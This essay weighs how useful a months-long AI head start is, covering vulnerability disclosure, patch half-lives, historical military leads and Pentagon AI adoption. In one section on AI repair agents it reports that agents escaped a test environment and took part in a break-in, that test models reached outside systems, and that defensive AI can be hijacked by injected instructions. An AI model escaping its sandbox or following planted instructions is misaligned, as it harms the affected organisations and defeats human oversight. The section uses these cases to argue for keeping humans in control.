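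VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. The 1,654 ledger entries marked as duplicates, more than a fifth of the ledger, are more worrying. VulnCheck thinks other people found many of these flaws while the reports were pending, in which case attackers could have found them too.

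In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to understand why. Part of the reason is that maintainers are overloaded with reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine security messages a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were using the same tools to report the same flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

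In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanner whose results they check themselves. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Both practices shift the work of checking to maintainers without reducing it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool included in countless devices, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by 6 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity. Curl has been examined unusually well, so the same scanner may be more useful to other projects.

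Repair goes faster when the finder owns the code. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described how the older Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Businesses that used Anthropic's Claude Security on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Careful checking also helps. KIberblick's small programme verifies each finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. That rate may not hold for thousands of reports, because Anthropic can't check findings fast enough.

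### How quickly organisations install patches

Once a patch exists, thousands of organisations have to install it. The best data concern flaws on CISA's list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. Attackers are already using these flaws, so organisations have most reason to fix them. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its 2026 data breach report and found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43.

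Qualys, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, gave Verizon more than a billion repair records covering four years. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses them to track how many instances of a flaw (roughly, one flaw on one machine) remain open after CISA lists the flaw. In 2025, 35% were still open after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% stayed open with no sign of repair.

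Organisations closed more vulnerability instances than ever, but the number of instances had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years. This is a problem for a repair programme that relies on finding more flaws, because each extra patch competes for the same technicians.

A simple formula shows what these speeds mean for a head start. If half of the remaining systems get a patch every h days, the share that has it after t days is

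1 − 2^(−t/h).

If the half-life h is 60 days, half the systems have the patch after 60 days and three-quarters after 120. The Qualys figure of 35% still open after 28 days implies a half-life of about 18.5 days. An older figure, which Telecompetitor attributes to CISA, is 55 days to fix half of critical flaws after patches become available. There seems to be no published half-life for industrial systems. The 365 days in the table would fit a plant that shuts down once a year and installs the patch at half of its shutdowns.

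| Half-life | Basis | Patched after 30 days | Patched after 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 days | Derived from Qualys data for 2025 | 68% | 99% |
| 55 days | Older figure for critical flaws | 31% | 78% |
| 365 days | Assumption for industrial controllers | 5.5% | 20% |

The pump controllers' patch was ready on day 134, 66 days before attackers catch up on day 200. With a half-life of 365 days, 12% of controllers would have the patch by then. Office software that uses the same library doesn't need the 90 days at the controller's maker, so its users would have 156 days to install the patch. Even with the slower half-life of 55 days, 86% of their systems would be patched in time. A head start of six or seven months is therefore much more useful for offices than for pumps.

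The formula assumes that every unpatched system is equally likely to be patched the next day, so it underestimates patching early on and overestimates it later. With a half-life of 18.5 days, 77% of instances should still be open after a week, but Security Point Break (2026) reports that Verizon found 60% to 70% open a week after detection. After 120 days, the formula predicts that 1% will be open, while the Qualys data suggest at least 9%. Diligent organisations patch within days, but some machines never get the patch, and attackers will look for them.

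The formula also counts systems, but an attacker may need only one that is unpatched. If a company has 20 exposed machines and each has a 90% chance of being patched, the chance that all 20 are patched is 12%, assuming the chances are independent. The half-life will probably be longer than 18.5 days for a flaw that AI has just found, because nobody is exploiting it yet and busy technicians will fix more urgent flaws first. It will also grow if the number of patches rises faster than the number of people who install them.

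The formula leaves out some problems that industrial operators face. Dragos found that 25% of the advisories it examined offered neither a patch nor another way to reduce the risk, and a half-life can't be calculated for a patch that doesn't exist. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which draws on Dragos's data, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a public exploit was 24 days in 2025, far less than the year a plant may wait for its next shutdown.

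However, most industrial flaws don't need an urgent patch. Dragos judged that only 3% required immediate action. Another 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for other protective measures, and the rest weren't worth fixing. A flaw in a controller matters less if an attacker can't reach the controller. If Dragos is right, a water utility would mainly need to identify and isolate the dangerous 3% within the head start, which is much easier than patching everything. But Dragos, a vendor, made that classification before the best AI models could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so 3% may now be too low.

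### The secret repair of 2008

A large repair has been done in secret before, on the internet's Domain Name System (DNS). DNS translates names, such as a bank's web address, into the numbers that computers use to find each other. When a user looks up a name, a server called a resolver requests the answer from other servers and stores it for a while. To recognise the genuine reply, resolvers relied largely on a random number with 65,536 possible values. An attacker could send forged replies that guessed at the number, but after a wrong guess they usually had to wait hours or days for the resolver to request the answer again.

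In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky realised that an attacker didn't have to wait between guesses. By asking for a series of made-up names at the same bank, the attacker could get a new guess each time, and a successful forgery could redirect the bank's real name as well. On 31 March, 16 engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a response. They kept the flaw secret for 99 days while the main suppliers of DNS software prepared patches, which the suppliers released together on 8 July. The patches made resolvers also vary the port number from which they sent each question, so an attacker had to guess two numbers, with up to billions of combinations.

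Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw at a conference on 6 August, which would have given operators 29 days to install the patches. One researcher worked out much of the flaw anyway, and a security company that knew the details published them by mistake on 21 July, leaving operators 13 days instead of 29. Working attack code followed within days. At the patching speed Qualys measured in 2025, operators would patch about 39% of systems in 13 days and 66% in 29.

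The flaw stayed secret while a few suppliers wrote the patches, but leaked soon after the public had something to study. This favours a short period of secrecy while a small group does the work that only it can do, after which the patches are publicised widely and installed quickly. But the engineers of 2008 had only one flaw to fix, a handful of suppliers could cover most of the affected servers, and the patch did not reveal exactly how the attack worked. A library like open62541 may be inside products that its maintainers have never heard of. Attackers also now have models that can turn some patches into exploits within hours, so operators can't count on even 13 days before attackers work out the flaw.

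### Triage, translation and distribution

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that the time gained will be wasted without a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop and deliver Covid vaccines. They divide the work into three parts.

Triage means choosing which defenders and which flaws come first. A small group of analysts with good information about dependencies could rank the defenders, but ranking the flaws takes many skilled reviewers. Ee and Kraprayoon give no budget for either task. The repair schemes that companies announced in May give some idea of the scale. According to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*, IBM and Red Hat promised $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to find flaws in open-source software and deliver tested patches. Chainguard, a smaller security company, promised $50 million and 100 engineers, and its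 staff would also maintain some projects that nobody else looks after. We can't tell from these announcements how many flaws the engineers will fix.

The second part, translation, turns a general model into a tool that a particular kind of operator can use safely. Ee and Kraprayoon would start in national laboratories with digital twins, which are detailed software copies of control systems. Engineers could test a tool on the copy of a water plant, have operators point out what wouldn't work in their own plants, and repeat. They give a cost for only one public programme, UPGRADE, run by the US health research agency ARPA-H. It is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, and it brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital technicians. Spending a similar sum on each of water, power and ports would come to about $120 million,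 which is little compared with the IBM project. But nobody knows whether $40 million is enough even for hospitals.

Operators who can't patch at all may need a tool that suggests other protections. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want laboratories, AI developers and utilities to build systems that recommend such protections based on what attackers are currently doing. They also want CISA to publish this kind of advice for every flaw on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Such advice would have helped the utility with the pump controllers, which could have acted months before its shutdown.

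Distribution, the third part, means getting the tool into use at places with hardly any technical staff. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest paying for teams of engineers to work temporarily inside utilities or hospitals, much as the software company Palantir places engineers with its military customers. They also mention a proposal for a national service scheme that would train people and send them where pay is too low to attract specialists.

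They don't estimate the cost, but the IBM figures, which work out at $250,000 per engineer, allow a rough calculation. Suppose an engineer costs this much a year and spends two weeks at each site, covering 25 sites a year. Visiting 1,000 utilities in a year would then take 40 engineers and $10 million. This would cover advice, isolation of exposed equipment and a working inventory, but not new controllers. Finding the engineers is harder than paying for a first round of visits, because utilities compete for them with banks and technology companies, and training new ones can take years. A six-month head start is too short to create this workforce, so governments would have to assemble it before the next dangerous model appears.

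Ee and Kraprayoon argue that security vendors may not do all this for profit, because small utilities and hospitals are a fragmented market with little money. They propose that governments promise to buy tools that meet a set standard. This would reward vendors for results, but a tool that suits a federal agency's network may still be useless to a rural water company.

### When the repairer is an AI agent

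If people are the bottleneck, the obvious remedy is to let AI agents (models that take actions on their own) write and install the patches. Abbasi thinks repair has reached a limit that no process with human review and approval can beat, and recommends automatic repair. Qualys sells such a system, but its data support the claim about the limit. AI has already saved time in emergencies. Ondrejka reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, AI reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken people days.

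Repair is riskier than investigation because it changes a working system. In 2024 a faulty human-written update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and disrupted airports. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10% of the time. If that rate held for patches, 1,000 of them could add 100 or more new flaws. Testing would catch some of these, but it is part of the human work that automation is supposed to reduce. CSIS found that the best results for AI repair still come from pilots and controlled settings.

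An agent can also do more than its task requires. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had escaped from a test environment. Nine days after OpenAI admitted this, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had reached outside systems during tests, and two of the affected organisations had not noticed. Those agents were being tested on attacks, with looser safeguards than a commercial repair tool would have, so we can't infer from these incidents how often a repair agent would misbehave. But the incidents show that a boundary the developer considers secure can fail. A repair agent in a water plant would start with permission to change equipment, so it would have fewer barriers to break through.

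Attackers can also target the agent itself. CSIS describes attacks that hide instructions in the text a defensive AI system reads, causing the system to leak information or use its capabilities against its owner. An agent that reads bug reports from strangers would be exposed to such attacks every day.

Ee and Kraprayoon would extend trust to automated tools gradually, with people keeping control of critical decisions until a tool has proved reliable in real conditions. How much control people need depends on whether a mistake can be undone. On an office laptop, an agent could install a patch, check that the machine still works and restore the old version if it doesn't. On a pump controller, the agent could safely write the patch, test it on a digital twin and prepare the instructions, while an engineer decides when to install it. That would shorten the 90 days at the controller's maker,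 but not the wait for the yearly shutdown.

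## What were earlier short leads in technology worth?

A head start of six or seven months helps a defender who can finish the repairs in that time. A state that wants an enduring advantage, the goal set out in the US memorandum of June 2026, needs more than that, because its rivals will catch up and may then do better. Governments have had short technological leads before, and political scientists disagree about why some lasted longer than others.

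### Money, diffusion or complexity

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. An innovation that is expensive but suits existing forces should spread quickly among rich states, so the inventor's lead should be short. One that forces an army to reorganise should spread slowly, even to states that can easily afford it. The theory would be weaker if poor states often adopted costly innovations quickly, or if rigid organisations adopted disruptive ones as readily as flexible organisations do. The second possibility is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of flexibility. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age to predict whether it would take up suicide bombing, but Andrea and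 Mauro Gilli argued in H-Diplo/ISSF that the group's size would be a better measure.

Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers, which keep improving, have many uses and work best in combination with other technologies. On a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he discussed his research on two industrial revolutions and the rivalry between the United States and Japan in information technology. He concluded that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads a technology through its economy than on dominating innovation in the newest industries, which is the usual explanation. He limits this claim to economic leadership and doesn't offer it as a full account of what makes a great power.

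Ding and Dafoe (2021) extend the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power*, using electricity as their example. Engineers had a practical generator by 1871 and a steam turbine to drive one by 1884, but military uses were still spreading in the 1920s and 1930s. Factories had also been slow to benefit. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy, and the large gains came only after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but it had too few electrical firms and engineers to build on that. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. If a country with a weak industrial base took the lead through a single invention and kept it, that would be evidence against Ding and Dafoe's argument.

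*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that modern weapons are hard to copy because they are so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each extra part can interfere with many others. Much of the knowledge of how to make them work together is tacit, meaning that engineers learn it from experience and can't fully write it down. The United States once lost such knowledge about a material used in its nuclear warheads. It had few records and almost none of the original staff, and it took ten years and more than $90 million to make the material again. Stolen plans may therefore be of limited use. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them.

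This theory predicts short leads for simple weapons and long ones for complex weapons. If a rival quickly matched a very complex weapon, that would be evidence against the theory. Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, objected in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that governments sign treaties against the spread of weapons because technical barriers alone don't stop it. He also thinks that many important weapons, such as cruise missiles, are easier to master than the theory suggests.

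### HMS Dreadnought, 1906

Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in February 1906 and had it in service by the end of that year. It carried ten large guns of one size instead of the mixture of large and medium guns on earlier battleships, and its turbine engines made it faster than any rival. According to Gilli and Gilli, it had the firepower of two or three older battleships.

The idea was public, as the Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had described such a ship in a British naval yearbook in 1903, according to Theatrum Belli's *10 février 1906 : Lancement du cuirassé révolutionnaire « HMS Dreadnought »*. Japan started building one five months before Britain did, but ran short of heavy guns and fitted four instead of the planned twelve. The United States began design work in 1904 and finished its first two ships in early 1910.

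Germany had known of the concept since 1903 but kept drawing up obsolete designs until late 1905. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, feared that costlier ships would lose him political support. Germany's first equivalent, Nassau, entered service in October 1909, so Britain's lead over its main rival lasted just under three years. Germany might have caught up sooner if Tirpitz had acted on what he knew.

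Britain used those years to build more ships. When war broke out in 1914, it had 29 dreadnoughts to Germany's 17, counting the faster and more lightly armoured battlecruisers, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. By then the German ships were as good as the British ones and in some respects better. At Jutland in 1916, the war's largest naval battle, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets. But Britain had 37 dreadnoughts there to Germany's 21, and it kept control of the North Sea.

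Dreadnought also made Britain's own large fleet of older battleships obsolete, along with everyone else's. Historians disagree about whether this sacrifice served any purpose. Arthur Marder, whose work dominated the subject for decades, thought that Admiral John Fisher built the ship to meet the German threat. Jon Sumida later emphasised money, arguing that Britain could no longer afford enough modern warships for all its commitments and that Fisher was looking for a cheaper way to stay ahead. Angus Ross goes further in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, arguing that Fisher wanted to replace battleships with submarines and fast cruisers. The 1905 budget supports this view, since it provided for four armoured cruisers and only one battleship. If Ross is right, the Royal Navy misused its lead by starting an expensive race in a kind of ship that its own chief thought was becoming obsolete.

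### The tank, 1916 to 1918

Britain first used tanks in battle on 15 September 1916, on the Somme. It had 49 available, and many broke down before they reached the German lines. The attack gained some ground but revealed the weapon to Germany before Britain had enough tanks to exploit the surprise. At Cambrai in November 1917, nearly 400 fighting tanks broke through strong defences in a day. Germany began counter-attacking ten days later and recovered much of the ground.

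Britain's lead in tanks lasted 18 months, until German-built tanks first fought in March 1918. Germany could have built tanks earlier, but its army gave priority to other weapons and relied on artillery to stop British tanks. Germany completed only about 20 tanks of its own model and used captured tanks more.

At Amiens on 8 August 1918, more than 400 British tanks helped win one of the decisive battles of the war. Four days later only six were fit to fight. Tim Travers argues in *How the War Was Won* (1992) that British commanders failed to make full use of tanks in the final months. J. P. Harris is more doubtful in *Men, Ideas and Tanks* (1995) about what such slow, unreliable machines could have achieved, and the losses after Amiens support him. Artillery, the blockade and the arrival of American troops also contributed to Germany's defeat, so historians can't isolate the tank's effect.

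Britain didn't keep its lead in armoured warfare. When Germany invaded France in 1940, the Allies had more tanks, and many were better armed and armoured than the German ones. Karl-Heinz Frieser shows in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that Germany's advantage came largely from organisation. Germany fitted its tanks with radios and grouped them in armoured divisions so that they could manoeuvre together, while France spread many of its tanks among the infantry.

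### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Japan surrendered within days of the second bombing, though historians still argue over how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the American test.

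For most of the next four years, the United States had very few bombs. David Alan Rosenberg, in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), counts nine in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in July 1948. None was kept assembled, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to put one together. About 30 aircraft could carry them. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but those planes couldn't carry atomic bombs.

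The American atomic monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of eastern Europe. David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to look intimidated. It may have helped to deter a Soviet attack on western Europe, but that is hard to show, since there is little evidence that Stalin was planning one.

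The US government also overestimated how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Spies had given the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, and Holloway thinks this saved it a year or two. It still had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants, which took most of the four years the monopoly lasted.

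### Allied codebreaking in the Second World War

German forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine whose rotors replaced each letter with another and moved after every keystroke. Polish mathematicians first broke it in 1932 and explained their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as a standard opening to a weather report. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so they could rule out many positions for the phrase. Electrical machines then searched for rotor settings that would produce the intercepted text.

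Britain read the German air force's Enigma regularly from May 1940 and naval Enigma from mid-1941, which let it steer convoys away from submarines. The advantage lasted, with interruptions, until the end of the war. In February 1942 the Atlantic submarines began using a fourth rotor, and Britain could hardly read their messages for ten months. Meanwhile, German codebreakers were reading an Allied convoy cipher, which they did until June 1943, and neither side knew that the other was reading its messages.

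The Allies took great care to hide that they could read German messages encrypted with Enigma. Before attacking a supply convoy they knew about from these messages, they would often send a reconnaissance aircraft where the convoy's crew would see it, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found the convoy. Germany investigated its losses several times and concluded that Enigma was safe.

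Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later became the official historian of British intelligence, estimated that the codebreaking there shortened the war by at least two years. Nobody can test this estimate, and it assumes that the war in Europe would have continued long after the United States had atomic bombs. John Keegan is more sceptical in *Intelligence in War* (2003). In May 1941 the British commander on Crete knew the German plan of attack in detail but still lost the island, partly because he had too few aircraft, heavy weapons and radios.

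In the Pacific, American codebreakers learned in 1942 that the Japanese navy was about to attack Midway. The US Navy had its carriers waiting and sank four Japanese carriers while losing one of its own. This advantage would have lasted even if Japan had changed its codes the next day, because Japan needed years to replace the carriers.

### What outlasted each lead

| Case | Length of lead | Ease of copying | Rival's speed of adoption | Secrecy | Lasting effect |
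|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | Under 3 years | Fairly easy for a rich country with shipyards | Equivalent ship in 1909, 17 by 1914 | Idea public from 1903 | Lead in design lost, lead in numbers kept |
| Tank | 18 months | Machine easy to copy, tactics harder | About 20 German-built tanks by the end of the war | Lost on first use | Some help towards victory in 1918; Germany ahead by 1940 |
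| Atomic bomb | 4 years | Hard, because of the materials | First test in 1949 | Design stolen | Monopoly lost, with little political gain in Europe |
| Codebreaking | About 5 years, with gaps | Rival could end the lead by changing its ciphers | Germany read some Allied ciphers until 1943 | Kept throughout the war | Lead ended with the war, after helping to decide battles |

Britain's lead in number of battleships is the only one in the table that lasted, and it came mainly from shipyards and budgets that existed before 1906. Without them, the new design would have given Britain a lead of about three years. The American lead at Midway could have ended at any moment, but Japan's loss of carriers there changed the rest of the Pacific war. A government can gain a lasting benefit from a temporary lead if it uses the lead to do something its rival can't undo later.

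In these cases, the length of the lead explains little of its value. The United States got less from four years of atomic monopoly than from a few weeks of reading Japanese messages before Midway. In 1942 it was at war, and the codebreakers told it where to send ships it already had. After August 1945 it was at peace and unwilling to start an atomic war, and its few bombs were a weak threat in disputes such as the one over Berlin.

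Horowitz's theory explains these cases fairly well. Dreadnoughts cost a great deal but needed only modest changes in a navy that already had battleships, and other rich countries soon built them. Tanks required new kinds of units and tactics, and the country that reorganised best overtook the inventor. The theory explains codebreaking less well, because Germany only had to suspect that someone was reading its messages to end the Allied advantage, without adopting anything itself.

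Gilli and Gilli use Dreadnought as their example of easy copying and compare it with the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. They found that Germany needed three to five years to match the British ship, while China's stealth aircraft was still inferior twenty years after the programme began. According to the Gillis' reply in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Farley objects that Dreadnought mostly recombined existing technologies. If he is right, the comparison exaggerates how much harder copying has become. The atomic bomb is also a difficult case for their argument, because it was among the most complex weapons of its day and the Soviet Union matched it in four years with the help of the kind of espionage they consider overrated. They could answer that a 1945 bomb was still far simpler than an F-22.

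The four cases barely test Ding's theory, because none of them is a general-purpose technology, but a by-product of the codebreaking offers some support. By 1944 British engineers had built Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, to attack another German cipher. The government kept it secret for about thirty years, and the United States came to dominate computing. Ding and Dafoe credit much of the country's success in using computers to American universities, which adapted better than foreign ones to the demand for new skills. Britain did far less to spread knowledge of how to build and use computers.

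### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these four leads because they belong to major wars and seemed to have consequences. Few people have heard of Russia's electronic countermeasures of 1904. Suppose 100 short leads occurred in the past century and ten of them changed a war. If historians write books about those ten and only two of the others, readers will think short leads usually matter, even though 90 of the 100 did not.

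Scholars' lists of innovations are skewed too. Ding and Dafoe point out that a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, doesn't include electricity, presumably because it spread slowly and had no dramatic debut. Secrecy also distorts the record. Historians of the Second World War explained Allied successes without mentioning Bletchley Park until 1974, when the British government let former officials write about it. Other secret leads, including useless ones, may still be missing.

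A better test would follow every new technology from a period, whether or not it became famous. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, on the Journal of Politics blog, describes a study closer to this. The study found that since at least 1850, non-Western countries have generally adopted new weapons much faster than other new technology. This suggests that leads in weapons tend to be shorter than leads in productive technology, since a country can buy a rifle without being able to make one. But a country that buys weapons may not use them well, and the comparison doesn't show how often a short lead decided an outcome.

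### The cost of a second copy

Copying software costs much less than copying ships or bombs. If the first example of a technology costs F to develop and each unit costs c to make, a country that wants n units pays

F + nc.

A spy who steals the plans can save a country most of F, but the country still has to pay c for every unit. Dreadnought cost about £1.8 million, and knowing its design did not make the next battleship cheap. For an atomic bomb, c includes plutonium or enriched uranium, which other countries can try to withhold. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher, notes in an essay for the Modern War Institute that the physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built a bomb.

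With software, c is close to zero. A thief who copies a finished program gets the working product along with the design, and can make more copies for almost nothing. The barriers that Gilli and Gilli describe therefore apply only in part. The Soviet Union couldn't make the American propellers without better milling machines, but copying a file requires no comparable machine. But some software, such as the flight software of an F-35, is of little use without the equipment it controls, and large AI models need expensive computers to run. The thief also lacks the experience of the people who made the software, so improving the stolen version may still be slow.

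A secret way of breaking into software can also lose its value faster than a warship. A navy that knew all about Dreadnought still had to build a fleet to match it, but an attack on a software flaw stops working on every machine that installs the patch. Like a broken cipher, an unpatched flaw is useful for as long as the other side doesn't know about it or is slow to change its systems.

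## Can a short lead in deploying AI become a lasting advantage?

An army or a power company gains nothing from a better model until its people can use it. A capability lead is the time by which one side's best model is ahead of the other's. A deployment lead is the time by which one side has a capability working in its organisations before the other does. A simple sum connects them:

deployment lead = capability lead + rival's deployment time − own deployment time.

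Suppose one side's best model is 4 months ahead of its rival's. The rival needs 10 months to put a new model to work, and the leading side's organisations need 12. The deployment lead is then 4 + 10 − 12 = 2 months. If the leading side's government gets the model a month before release, its staff can start a month sooner, and the lead becomes 3 months. But if they take 18 months instead of 12, the lead becomes −3 months, which means the leading side gets its model working three months after its rival does, despite the early access.

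Deploying a model a month faster is worth as much as getting access a month early, and it doesn't make anyone else wait for the model. An organisation that needs a year or more to deploy could also save far more time this way than a 30-day early-access window would give it. The comparison works best for one use at a time, because deployment times vary so much. A security team can use a new model to check its own code within days, while a ship's crew may wait years for new equipment.

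### How fast the US and Chinese armed forces adopt AI

The 10 and 12 months above are placeholders, because there seem to be no published measurements of how long either country's armed forces take to deploy a new model. An article in The Cipher Brief claims that a lead of a few months over China is effectively meaningless because armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. That doesn't follow if both sides are equally slow, because a four-month capability lead then produces a four-month deployment lead, whether deployment takes one year or five. But if each side needs years, their deployment times could easily differ by more than four months, and that difference would decide who is ahead.

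In January 2026 Hegseth signed a strategy that treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than moving imperfectly. Dotterrer's essay for the Modern War Institute says the Pentagon now has to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Integration probably means much less than full use, which would put the American deployment time at one month and the lead in the example at 13 months. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between a prototype and a tool that people trust in operations. They need clean data, clear rules about who may decide what, and connections to old systems. Many also need a link to a distant data centre, and an enemy would try to cut that link. In March the Army announced a project to build AI that works without such links, but it was still at an early stage when the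 article appeared.

Money and staff cause further delays. Pentagon rules sort spending into research, procurement and maintenance, but a commercial AI product falls into all three at once. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, this mismatch often delays software purchases for months and sometimes stops them. Agencies also lack secure computers to run the models on. In 2025 the top salary on the main federal pay scale was $195,200, while a median software engineer at an AI company earned more than $500,000. The institute campaigns for faster adoption, so it went looking for obstacles, but the pay gap is easy to check. Dotterrer, who was in the first group of officers in an Army AI training programme, says its graduates have had worse promotion prospects than other officers. The Army created a separate career track for AI specialists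 in December 2025.

Dotterrer thinks China has an advantage in adoption because its institutions are set up to move civilian technology into military use easily. The Cipher Brief article mentions Chinese drone programmes and DeepSeek's role in modernising the Chinese army's healthcare system. These are examples of adoption, but they don't show how long it took, and a healthcare system is very different from a weapon. The article also cites a Stanford index that ranks the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, against 61% for Singapore. Those figures cover civilian use, and the article gives no equivalent for China. China may well deploy AI faster than the United States, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

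### Elbaum's plan for an exclusive window

Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, published his plan on 5 June 2026, three days after Trump signed the executive order. Staff from the Pentagon's AI office would work inside the leading AI companies and follow new models months before release. If they saw a large jump in ability, the Pentagon would negotiate a period in which only the US military could use the model.

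The National Security Council would issue a "strategic overmatch" designation (overmatch is military jargon for overwhelming superiority) to provide legal cover for delaying the release. The government would pay the company an "overmatch premium" for lost sales. The designation would depend on a judgement about national security, so a model could qualify even if it posed no particular danger to the public.

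During the window, the military would refine the model on fresh data from the region where it expected to use the model. Every update would have to pass automated tests to ensure it kept the abilities soldiers relied on. Engineers would also build the model into whole workflows instead of leaving it as a separate tool. Elbaum thinks this refinement matters most in the long run because rivals will eventually copy the underlying model. He concedes that the Pentagon's current testing can't keep up with the pace of updates.

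Elbaum counts on a new American model every four to six months to keep the military a generation ahead of rivals that copy. This argument is stronger for models than for the armies that use them. In the earlier hypothetical, American units get each model working 12 months after its release, and the rival's units get an equivalent working after 14. If a new model comes out every 5 months, American units have a newer generation for only 2 months in every 5, and both sides use the same generation for the other 3. A month of exclusive use would raise the 2 months to 3.

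A country stays a generation ahead all the time only if its deployment lead is at least as long as the gap between releases. In this example, the United States would have to cut its deployment time from 12 months to 10 with the exclusive month, or to 9 without it. More frequent releases shorten the lead required, but each generation then adds less, and soldiers have to change tools more often.

The window would also be worth little if another company released an equivalent model. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview within weeks, so the Pentagon would need similar deals with every leading developer. Elbaum acknowledges that companies would fear losing customers and staff to competitors that hadn't agreed to wait. He gives no figure for the premium, which would have to cover these losses for several companies.

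### Repairs that stay made

A lead of a few months could still matter after it ends if something gained during it lasts. Repairs are the most secure gain of this kind because they remain in place even if the side that made them loses its lead. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a country's water systems, and operators fix 80 before attackers have an equivalent model. When the lead ends, attackers can exploit the other 20, but the 80 stay fixed.

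The gain shrinks over time, though, because suppliers add new code with new flaws, and the next model may find dozens of old flaws that this one missed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that the owners of critical infrastructure can stay ahead of attackers. Some of the owners' systems run software whose maker has gone out of business and can no longer patch it.

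Repairs may also fail to put one country ahead of another. If an American company patches an operating system that the United States and China both use, both countries become safer. The balance shifts only when the repaired system is one the rival doesn't use, such as the software of a particular weapon.

### Experience and data

Early users learn things that a rival can't download. Dotterrer argues that AI research spreads within months, but the skill of fitting a general model to a particular military problem stays with the people and organisations that have done it. Early use also produces records of what worked, the kind of data Elbaum wants to use for refinement.

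The advantage of an early start shrinks if both sides learn at the same rate. With a lead of three months, one army has six months of experience when its rival has three, or twice as much. Three years after the rival started, it has 39 months to the rival's 36, or 8% more. The speed of learning matters more than the starting date, and an army at war may learn fastest. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine has shown how to adapt AI-guided drones during a battle, and that the United States is still learning how to do so. An army also loses experience when trained officers leave, and its data about an enemy's tactics become outdated when the enemy changes them.

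Early adopters also have more of the accidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that the winner will be whoever accumulates the largest benefits after subtracting the losses from AI failures. Suppose an early adopter gains 10 units of benefit a month and loses 3 to accidents. A rival that starts three months later also gains 10 but manages its risks better and loses only 2. The rival catches up 21 months after it starts and is ahead from then on. These invented numbers illustrate Jackson's claim that even a modest advantage in managing risk can cancel a head start.

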